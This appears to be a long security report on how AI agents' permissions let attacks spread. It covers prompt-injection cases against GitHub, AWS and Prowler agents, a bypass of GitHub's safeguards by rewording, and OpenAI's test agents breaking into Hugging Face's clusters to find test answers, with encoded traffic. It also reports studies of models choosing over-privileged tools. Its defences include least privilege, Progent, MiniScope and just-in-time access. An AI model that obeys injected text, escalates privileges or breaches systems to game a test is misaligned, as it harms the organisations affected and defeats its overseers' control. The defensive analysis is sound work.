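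Invariant Labs found no flaw in the MCP server's code. The agent had combined two permissions that it legitimately held. By default, the desktop application asked users to approve each tool call, but many users choose to allow all calls automatically. Invariant Labs recommended limiting the agent to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such limits, though the advice follows directly from the attack. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning its MCP server's tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets (GitHub, 2025). This can stop an agent from leaking an access token, but it would miss a salary or a relocation plan because neither looks like a credential.

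A similar attack worked on GitHub's own agents a year later. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) reports a test of Agentic Workflows, a GitHub feature that lets teams write automated jobs in ordinary language for an agent to carry out. The agent in the test could read other repositories in the same organisation, including a private one. Levi, a researcher at the security company Noma, opened a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from the private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request.

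GitHub says in its documentation that these agents can read other repositories only if someone configures an access token that covers them. An organisation without such a token would not be open to this attack, so Levi overstates the exposure by suggesting that an attacker needed only to find an organisation using the feature and open an issue. Noma asked GitHub to warn users about sharing tokens between repositories, but The Next Web's *GitLost* reported in July 2026 that GitHub had not done so. Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (2026) later said that GitHub had updated its documentation but that Noma still considered the underlying design unsafe. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma also advises organisations to restrict what their agents can post publicly.

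## How far has access spread in cloud accounts and server clusters?

The agents in the GitHub cases worked on code repositories. Security companies have also demonstrated how an attacker could use an agent in a cloud account, but the two best-documented demonstrations did not follow the access very far. The most fully measured case of agents moving between systems occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing themselves broke into Hugging Face and took control of several of its server clusters.

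### Instructions in a machine's label

Cloud customers can label their machines with tags, often to record which team is responsible for each one. Orca Security tested whether text in a tag could influence an agent that security staff use. Its researchers installed Prowler, an open-source program that checks cloud accounts for security problems and has included an AI agent since late 2025. They gave it read access to the virtual machines in a demonstration account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

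The researchers wrote an instruction into one machine's tag, ran a scan and then asked the agent questions. The first instruction made it answer in pirate speech, a common and harmless test for prompt injection. With later instructions, they tried to make it list its tools and then run one. That tool only returned a list, which appeared in the conversation.

In the test, someone with permission to edit a tag could influence an agent that they might have no right to use. But the agent could not change anything in the account, and the researchers did not gain access to a second system.

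The rest of Orca's scenario is hypothetical. An intruder takes over a program that tracks cloud costs, fails to get further over the network, and finds that the program's cloud role can edit tags. They leave an instruction in a machine's tag and wait for a security engineer to ask the agent about that machine. Orca warns that such attacks could lead to stolen credentials or let the attacker run code, but that would require an agent with more powerful tools than the one it tested. It also points out that a tag could lead an agent to recommend the attacker's website to an engineer, which would require no tools.

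Orca reports no response from AWS or Prowler's developers. Its advice includes giving agents fewer permissions and masking text that outsiders can edit. With masking, a program replaces the text before the model sees it and restores it in the answer. This would keep instructions in a tag from reaching the model, but the agent could no longer use the tag for tasks such as working out which team to contact.

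### Cloud credentials inside a code sandbox

BeyondTrust's demonstration went further and reached credentials for a customer's cloud account. It involved Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for building and running agents. Its Code Interpreter component gives an agent a sandbox for running code, and AWS's software kit has a function that installs extra packages there.

Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, found that this function did not check package names strictly enough. According to Smith, a specially written name could run commands inside the sandbox. Those commands could obtain temporary cloud credentials only if the customer had attached a cloud role to the sandbox, and what the attacker could do with the credentials depended on the permissions the customer had given that role.

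Any use of the credentials by an attacker was hypothetical. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes the theft as something the flaws could allow. An attacker would also have to get the name to the function, perhaps by influencing which package the agent chose.

AWS needed two attempts to fix the problem. Its bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), published on 17 June, attributes the first flaw to an incomplete blocklist, the same weakness Hardy had seen in lists of forbidden file names at Tymshare. AWS had released a stricter check in April, but Garcia found a way around that too. The version released in July makes the system treat the whole name as text, much as a parameterised query does for a database.

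AWS (2026) thanked Garcia and BeyondTrust in its bulletin on the second flaw. It told customers to upgrade or, if they could not, to keep untrusted or model-generated input away from the function. Both flaws scored 7.3 out of 10 on an older version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one.

This was a conventional programming error, and fixing it does not reduce the role's permissions. The sandbox is meant to run code, so a customer who attaches a powerful role still has to consider what an agent under someone else's influence could do with it. Mitch Ashley, an analyst quoted by Smith, said the sandbox had worked as designed and that the impact now depends on what happens inside it.

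In October, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) reported another attack chain in the same service. One malicious prompt could let an attacker steal credentials and then compromise other agents in the same AWS account and region. This path is longer than the one Garcia demonstrated, and it makes the account a more important boundary than the individual agent.

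### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face. They gained access to its systems themselves, and no outsider had injected instructions into them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. It describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face stored the test's solutions and concluded that the agents were looking for them.

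The case therefore provides little evidence about how easily an outsider could steer an agent into doing the same. It is still useful because Hugging Face recorded which permissions let the agents move from one system to the next, and those permissions would have worked for anyone who held them.

Hugging Face first described the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The campaign lasted four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure.

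Investigators recovered 17,613 actions, according to Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 7,677 of them took place on Saturday 11 July, when the agents moved from one worker machine to several clusters (groups of servers that run programs under shared management).

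Redwood Research, which investigated the incident without payment from OpenAI, put the number of agents involved at roughly 1,200, though descriptions of the incident usually refer to a single agent.

### Which identities opened which systems

The agents entered through the system that processes datasets uploaded by Hugging Face's users. Flaws in that system exposed a worker's stored secrets and then let the agents run code on that worker. After that, the agents relied mainly on credentials and permissions that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept.

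| Identity | How the agents obtained it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Database account | They read its password in the worker's settings | An internal database for the dataset service |
| The server's own cloud role | The worker could request the role's credentials | The cluster's management system, which treated the agents as the server |
| Storage software's account | The cluster issued tokens for it on request | The right to start programs anywhere in the cluster, which led to full control of servers |
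| Private-network key | It was in a store of 136 keys | The internal network used for automated builds |
| Connector's administrator account | Its credential was in the same store | Full control of several clusters |
| Token-signing key | It was among the cluster's secrets | The ability to create valid identity tokens |
| GitHub application | The agents obtained a token for it | Write access to a few internal repositories |

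The failure involving the storage software's account is the least familiar kind. The agents requested its tokens through a documented function of the cluster instead of stealing them, and the tokens were valid for 24 hours. As trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* explains, the account could create programs across the whole cluster, and no rule stopped a new program from having full access to the server it ran on. The agents used this to spread to eleven servers, with programs that restarted themselves if someone deleted them.

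The database password had no expiry date. Delinea, which sells access-control software, reports in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that the agents logged in to the database six minutes after taking control of the server. This was the only database they breached, and they read it without changing it. The password mattered less to the spread than the other credentials because it gave the agents access to one system and no way to reach others.

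Between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, the agents read the cluster's secrets, including a single object that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote that everything afterwards "descends from it". One of the keys could add machines to Hugging Face's private network, which ran on Tailscale's software, and Tailscale says the agents used it to enrol 181 devices. The key was reusable and long-lived, and the agents did not need to exploit any flaw in the network software.

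Delinea overstates how much of the intrusion consisted of reading credentials. It counts ten such reads among twelve steps, but its own step-by-step list labels only four as reads. Others involve logging in with a credential, creating one or running code, and the list omits the step in which the agents used the storage software's excessive permissions. Delinea's broader point holds, since the agents rarely had to defeat a log-in check. But some of the damage came from overly broad permissions, and hiding the passwords better would not have prevented it.

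### One administrator credential for many clusters

Hugging Face ran an internal connector, a service that let other programs reach its clusters. It had given the connector one credential for all the clusters and put the connector's account in a group with unrestricted rights. The company acknowledged that this was a mistake.

At 22:43 on 11 July, the agents used the stolen credential to gain administrator rights on two clusters within one second. The connector had also given them a list of the clusters it served, including their addresses. Delinea reports that they then reached most of the clusters where the account had the same rights. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that they went from running code on one worker to administering several clusters in under 13 hours.

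The connector could reach every cluster. Giving each cluster a separate, limited credential would have removed most of those connections, as long as Hugging Face did not keep all the new credentials in the same store. An intruder who opened a shared store would still get them all.

Sharing the credential among many clusters also made the investigation harder, because a log entry with the account's name does not show which cluster used it.

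### What the agents did not reach

The agents had administrator rights on several clusters but did limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. Checks of the company's published software packages and system images found them clean. At the time, the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Its later timeline reported that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets of test solutions.

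Several controls limited the spread:

- The server's cloud role did not permit changes to cloud resources. The agents asked whether various destructive actions would succeed, without trying to carry them out, and received refusals.
- Permission checks refused 84 operations on the credential store and the clusters' keys.
- The main production database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved addresses. The agents' two attempts to connect timed out.
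- The agents opened a proposed code change to test the automated build system, but its rules blocked them from altering the build. Reviewers found no unauthorised change in released software.

The harm was limited partly because the agents never tried to carry out the destructive actions. They also had write access to some repositories, but they were looking for answers to a test. An intruder who wanted to sell data or hold it to ransom might have used the same administrator rights very differently. The controls on this list would still have applied, but the small amount the agents took is a poor guide to how much harm their access made possible.

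These findings rest largely on Hugging Face's own logs. noze notes that no outside forensic analysis has confirmed them, although OpenAI's report confirms that the intrusion took place. The logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A first automated scan found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after they decoded the traffic. Even so, Hugging Face is probably not hiding a much worse outcome, since it published its own configuration mistakes in such detail.

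### Repairs

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset system, removed the agents' programs and rebuilt the affected servers. It then changed the permissions that had let the agents move. Programs in its clusters can no longer request the server's cloud credentials, and there are stricter rules on which programs can start. The company shut down the connector and began rebuilding it.

Hugging Face also replaced all the tokens and credentials in its infrastructure, including those for clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Delinea argues that replacing the credentials was the largest burden of the incident and resulted from how Hugging Face had stored them. In its account, the keys were long-lived, shared and kept in one place, so the company could not prove which ones the agents had left unused and had to replace them all. Delinea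 sells short-lived credentials as the remedy, but its explanation is still persuasive, because replacing keys for untouched clusters makes sense only if nobody can rule out that they were exposed.

Several of the stolen credentials worked from locations where they should not have been usable. The server's cloud credentials, for example, were used from two outside hosting companies. Hugging Face promised to tighten limits on where its credentials can be used and to add tools that flag unexpected locations. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

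### An ordinary failure, or a new problem?

Many security specialists saw little in the intrusion that was specific to AI. Before the detailed timeline appeared, trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* called it a control failure, because a machine that handled strangers' files could reach valuable credentials. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, called it an operational failure, though he directed much of his criticism at OpenAI for testing the agents in an environment that could not contain them.

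Delinea's analysis of the decisive mistakes supports this view. The mistakes were the storage account's excessive permissions, the missing rule on powerful programs, the connector's unrestricted rights and the catalogue it provided. Both these mistakes and the defences that worked were ordinary. An attacker didn't need to be fast to exploit the mistakes, and Delinea says a human would have succeeded too.

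Hugging Face drew a different lesson, writing that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It argued that agents can test more routes, replace a failed one sooner and leave far more evidence to sort through. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. By Delinea's count, the phases that reached Hugging Face's internal systems took 271 actions, or about 1.5%. The rest included setting up communications and working on other companies' systems, so not all of them were failed attempts to get in.

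The agents were also persistent enough to use credentials that had leaked long before. OpenAI found that they had used publicly exposed log-in details for four accounts at four other services. A person could also search old leaks for working passwords, but few attackers would have the patience to check them all.

The agents' ability to adapt after failures seems to explain the spread better than speed alone. The recovered actions average about 160 an hour over the whole campaign and 320 an hour on the busiest day. A conventional scanning program can send requests much faster, but it can't read an error message, work out why an attempt failed and try something different, thousands of times over a weekend. The timing on 11 July fits this explanation, because the agents spent most of their time finding a route. They needed almost ten hours to get from the worker's first cluster credential to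 full control of a server, then less than three more to become administrators of other clusters.

Nobody has measured how long a skilled human team would have taken on the same systems, so the size of the difference is unknown. The agents also worked without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI says the system-level guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That offers some reassurance about misuse by customers of those products, but the guardrails don't apply to attackers who run a model on their own machines.

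The agents' speed mattered most for detection. Hugging Face's security software recognised that the warning signs together pointed to an attack, but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team. The company says it lost valuable time as a result. Investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Commercial AI models refused to process the attack data, so the investigators switched to a model on their own servers, which let them finish the analysis in hours instead of days.

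A permission check, by contrast, works as well on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first, even when nobody is awake. If agents make attacks faster and more persistent, that is a reason to rely more on access control. The two views are compatible because weak access control explains how far the agents got, while their persistence explains why leaving known weaknesses in place has become riskier.

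Tailscale's example of such a weakness is a store from which someone could read 136 keys at once. Security teams used to treat this as a low priority because intruders worked at human speed. Delinea adds that companies tend to assess weaknesses one at a time. Each team may reasonably accept a small risk in its own system without knowing which risks other teams have accepted. The agents' route crossed systems belonging to different teams, so a review of any one system could have missed it.

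## How much does least privilege limit the spread?

At Hugging Face, limits on the server's cloud role restricted what the agents could do, but the storage software's broad permissions let them spread. Least privilege would have given both accounts only the permissions they needed.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

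Saltzer and Schroeder listed seven principles besides least privilege, two of which matter here. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in the rules then tends to block legitimate work, which people notice, instead of letting an intruder in unnoticed. "Least common mechanism" means sharing as few components as possible between users, since each shared component is a potential path for information. Cline's build cache was such a component. They meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a designer who breaks one should check whether it matters.

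### Permissions for an agent and permissions for a task

A company can fix an agent's permissions when it sets the agent up, or derive them again for each task. Let N(t) be the permissions that task t needs. An agent with fixed permissions that has to handle tasks t₁ to tₙ must hold

N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ)

An injection that arrives during any task can use all of these. If the system derives permissions per task, the injection can use only N(t) for the current task. An agent that both answers customers' questions and restarts servers would then have no access to the servers while it reads customers' messages.

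Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that business agents typically receive every tool their role might need and keep them all for every task. He proposes a fixed limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that narrows those permissions for each task, and a list of permissions that no agent may combine.

Narrowing permissions to the task is hard because users describe tasks in free text. If a user asks an agent to deal with a to-do list, the systems involved aren't known until the agent opens the list. Nobody writes a policy for each request, so software has to estimate which permissions the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that this estimate can be too narrow or too broad. If it is too narrow, the agent can't finish the task.

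The available tokens also often grant more access than the job requires. Permission to send Slack messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, even if the task involves only one colleague. Cline's tokens for publishing its editor extensions were similarly broad.

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to cover which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent passes to a helper. Common agent-building software covers only part of this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools to offer the model, but the paper faults such frameworks for not authorising each call separately. A model with access to a payment tool could therefore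 choose the amount and the recipient. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may likewise let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there.

Excess permissions are common in agents' add-ons too. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages that extend what an agent can do, and found that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, had more privilege than their tasks required.

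### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorization gateway that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on the call's details, such as the recipient of a message. Rules that forbid a call take effect before rules that allow one, and the gateway blocks any call that no rule covers. The check doesn't use a language model.

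However, a language model writes the rules. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outsiders. It can propose changes as the agent learns more.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

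The difficulty is that an honest to-do list and an injection can both lead the model to propose broader permissions. Progent therefore uses a solver, a conventional program that settles logical questions, to compare each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the solver finds that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not, the policy takes effect automatically. If it finds even one newly permitted call, the change needs approval. An injection that fools the model can therefore make it propose broader permissions, but they cannot take effect without approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

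*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that Progent's updates might loosen the rules after the agent read a malicious tool result. The solver resolves this objection only if someone rejects the bad proposals. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, which comparing two policies cannot establish.

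Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in utility. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

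These results are good, but they don't test monotonic confinement, because the researchers simulated a careless user by setting Progent to approve every expansion automatically. The low rates therefore depend on how well the policy-writing model, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, judged what each task needed. Its first policy alone brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. Human review brought it to 0%, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address. They also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs.

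Checking the details of each call seems to matter a great deal. An older defence that removed whole tools before the task began did worse than Progent on both security and utility, because it had to either block a tool the task needed or leave it fully open to misuse. A rule on the call's details could instead enforce Invariant Labs' recommended limit of one repository per session.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence about lateral movement, because an attack success rate measures how often an attacker reaches one goal, not how many other systems a successful attack would expose. Progent would also help less with an agent that runs commands on a server, since one command can do almost anything the agent's account can do. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, it can't check tools built into the agent.

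### MiniScope: permissions calculated from a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions instead of having a language model choose them. It uses OAuth scopes, which are named sets of permissions that a service can attach to a token. Each scope allows certain functions, such as listing messages or deleting a calendar event.

The agent first submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then selects scopes that cover every call in the plan, while minimising

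Σ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of functions that v unlocks. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately wouldn't always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy of scopes.

If the plan needs new permissions, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. It then checks each call against the granted scopes and attaches the real credential only to permitted calls, so the agent never holds the credential.

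Applied to existing products, the calculation showed that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more than they needed:

| Connector | Functions unlocked by the requested permissions | Functions unlocked by the minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
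| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors offered users only read access, but they also had permission to change and delete items, so someone who gained control of the token could have changed or deleted a user's emails and calendar events.

MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes, commercial models matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The requests were synthetic but covered ten real services. The researchers report no attack success rate, which prevents a direct security comparison with Progent.

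MiniScope also doesn't limit what an injection can do within a scope the user has already granted. If the user has let the agent send email, an injection can still change the recipient. If an injection needs a new scope, MiniScope asks the user for permission, but the user may not notice the problem. In one example, the user wants the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete that email. MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete messages. The user expects to approve sending, so the only warning is the mention of deletion.

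Counting functions is a rough way to measure privilege. One Google Calendar scope covers public events and another covers the user's own, but MiniScope can treat them as equivalent because they unlock the same functions, even though they are very different to someone looking for private appointments. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Two permissions may each be sufficient for a task without either containing the other, in which case least privilege doesn't determine which to grant.

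### Agents that choose more privilege than they need

Even good rules may allow more than the task requires, and the agent decides how much of that authority to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools had higher privileges. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company's database.

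The first call to each of the three ordinary tools failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions. The agent had five turns and faced no attacker. The researchers counted its choice as over-privileged if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Newer models may do better. Several models had some of their highest rates on infrastructure tasks, which is a concern for agents that manage servers.

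GPT-5.2 chose higher-privilege tools far more often after ordinary tools returned errors. It chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. An attacker who can make an ordinary service fail might lead an agent to use a more powerful one, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It reduced one small model's over-privileged rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructing models to follow least privilege helped somewhat, but less after repeated errors. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% of scenarios with little loss of general ability.

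*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler remedy in the same scenarios. Each tool's description was given a label stating the tool's type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The labels lowered the rate of over-privileged tool selection by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels with irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the models were responding to the content.

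On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the ordinary ones had each failed once, even though a second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. Labels combined with an instruction did better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any higher-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues present the labels as an addition to enforcement, not a substitute, which seems right given how many failures remained.

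In these scenarios, the ordinary tools were always enough, so an operator could have removed the powerful ones without blocking any task. Real operators rarely know in advance whether ordinary tools will be enough, and may keep a powerful one for the occasional task that needs it.

### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, whoever runs a system sets rules that its users and programs cannot override. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to agents in their SEAgent framework. They define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimal set needed for the user's request. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, so SEAgent doesn't try to calculate it.

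SEAgent attaches fixed security labels to each agent, tool and document store. It records how information moves between them, including from one agent to another, and applies rules to the resulting paths. A rule can block an action, allow it or require the user's approval. For example, a company could require approval whenever information from a tool that reads strangers' messages reaches a tool that makes payments. Progent checks each call separately, so it would miss a sequence of calls that is dangerous only as a whole.

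Ji and colleagues report that 0% of the attacks they tested against SEAgent succeeded, including poisoned documents and one agent misleading another. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates applications from each other, completed up to 34% fewer. Other attacks might still succeed, but the results suggest that general rules can provide strong protection without a new policy for each task.

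SEAgent's design assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when an outsider prompts them to. Yang and colleagues' results contradict this, as do the actions of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Rules about where information came from may not stop an agent that chooses an administrator's tool because an ordinary one returned an error. SEAgent also assumes that the tools are trustworthy and correctly labelled.

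### Minimal permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose a support agent has to read a customer's message, look up the order and send a reply. It needs permission for each step, so a system that follows least privilege will grant all three. But if the agent can look up any customer's order, a malicious message could lead it to send one customer's details to another.

The support agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these are hard to keep apart, because a single tool may provide more than one of them. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if the request only loads an image. Vendors usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route the data took, but they can't do this for users who combine tools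 from different sources.

A group of agents can have all three properties together even when no single agent does. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for this at the design stage by analysing how different agents' permissions combine across departments and security domains. This analysis extends the idea of blast radius from one agent to the whole group.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

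- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers agents that do damage without sending data out. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

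Meta's diagram overstates safety by labeling any two of the properties "safe". Someone has to decide which properties an agent has, and they may get it wrong if they rely on a list of its permissions, as they would have with Cline's agent. Meta's rule also applies only within one session, which is a weakness because an outsider's text that an agent saves in one session can take effect in a later one.

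### When a useful agent needs all three

One objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Meta's own example is an email assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies. Removing any one of these abilities would make the assistant much less useful.

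According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, Meta says an agent with all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison is stricter, saying that users who combine their own tools can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three. He doubts that filters can make the combination safe, because even one that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security.

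Human supervision is reasonable if approval requests are rare and clear. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions that needed approval. MiniScope's simulated Gmail users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on how cautious they were. People asked that often may stop reading the requests, and Invariant Labs found that many users already let their agents make every tool call without asking.

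Narrower permissions can reduce the need for supervision, but only if they restrict the right thing. An email assistant that may reply only to a message's sender can still leak private information, because the sender may be the attacker. Limiting what the assistant can read while it writes the reply would help more. If it can see only that conversation, it has little to reveal that the sender doesn't already know. But the user would lose the searches through older mail that made the assistant useful, and would have to decide which replies are worth the extra access.

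## What does just-in-time access add?

Just-in-time access adds a time limit to least privilege, which restricts what an agent can do with its credentials. An agent that restarts a web server twice a month doesn't need the server's key on the other days. With standing access, anyone who takes control of the agent on one of those days gets the key.

A credential can have a time limit and still grant too much access. At Hugging Face, the storage software's tokens expired after 24 hours, but until then they let the agents start programs anywhere in the cluster.

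### From request to expiry

Suppose a company's website is down and an agent has to log in to the web server to find out why. With just-in-time access, the process has five steps:

1. The agent requests access. The request names the agent, the user it is working for, the server and account it needs, the length of time and the reason.
2. A policy decides. Conventional software approves routine requests, refuses forbidden ones and passes the rest to a person.
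3. A broker, the component that issues credentials, creates one that works only for the approved account and period.
4. The agent uses the credential, or a gateway attaches it to the agent's calls so that the agent never sees it. The broker and the server both log the use.
5. The credential expires, or someone revokes it early because the task is finished or something looks wrong.

On the graph of the agent's connections, the arrow to the web server now exists only between steps 3 and 5. The blast radius is therefore much smaller most of the time than it would be with standing access. Over several weeks, though, the agent may request nearly everything it used to hold permanently. An injection stored in the agent's memory could take effect when the agent receives the access an attacker wants.

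### Servers, cloud roles and package registries

With ordinary SSH keys, an administrator copies the agent's public key to each server, and the key works until someone removes it. With SSH certificates, the servers trust a signing authority that the organisation runs. The agent creates a temporary key, and the authority signs a certificate that sets which accounts the key can open and when it expires. The certificate can also restrict the holder to a single command.

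OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, sets no expiry date on a certificate unless the person or program signing it chooses one. Certificates alone therefore don't provide just-in-time access. The server also checks the date only at log-in, so an open session continues after the certificate expires.

Cloud providers have issued temporary credentials for years. On AWS, a program that takes on a role normally receives credentials that last one hour. It can ask for as little as 15 minutes or, if the role's settings allow it, as much as 12 hours. The request can also include a policy, which limits the session to the permissions that both the role and the policy allow. To end a session early, an administrator usually adds a rule that refuses every session begun before a certain time. This also interrupts the role's legitimate users, which is one reason to prefer short sessions.

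For software packages, the equivalent is trusted publishing. An automated release job gets a signed statement from the service it runs on, such as GitHub Actions, identifying the job's repository and release process. If these match what the maintainers have registered, the package registry issues a temporary credential. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, that credential lasts 15 minutes. npm also offers trusted publishing, and in late 2025 it cut the maximum lifetime of newly issued traditional publishing tokens to 90 days. That limit would not have prevented the unauthorized Cline release, which came 20 days after the injection attempt.

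Adding the temporary method does nothing about older credentials. Someone has to find and delete them, and Cline deleted the wrong one.

### What attackers do with long-lived secrets

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agent framework built for offensive security, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Applications use these secrets to prove their identity to other services. The attackers' agents then used the secrets to act as those applications inside the organisations that relied on them.

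Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that, from 28 October, researchers saw a single internet address signing in to organisations' cloud environments with leaked credentials that still worked. In one case the attackers stole data and further credentials from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, including from the vaults where customers keep their secrets. This was ordinary lateral movement with stolen credentials, in which agents did the searching and much of the follow-up, and the attackers did not have to inject anything into a victim's agent.

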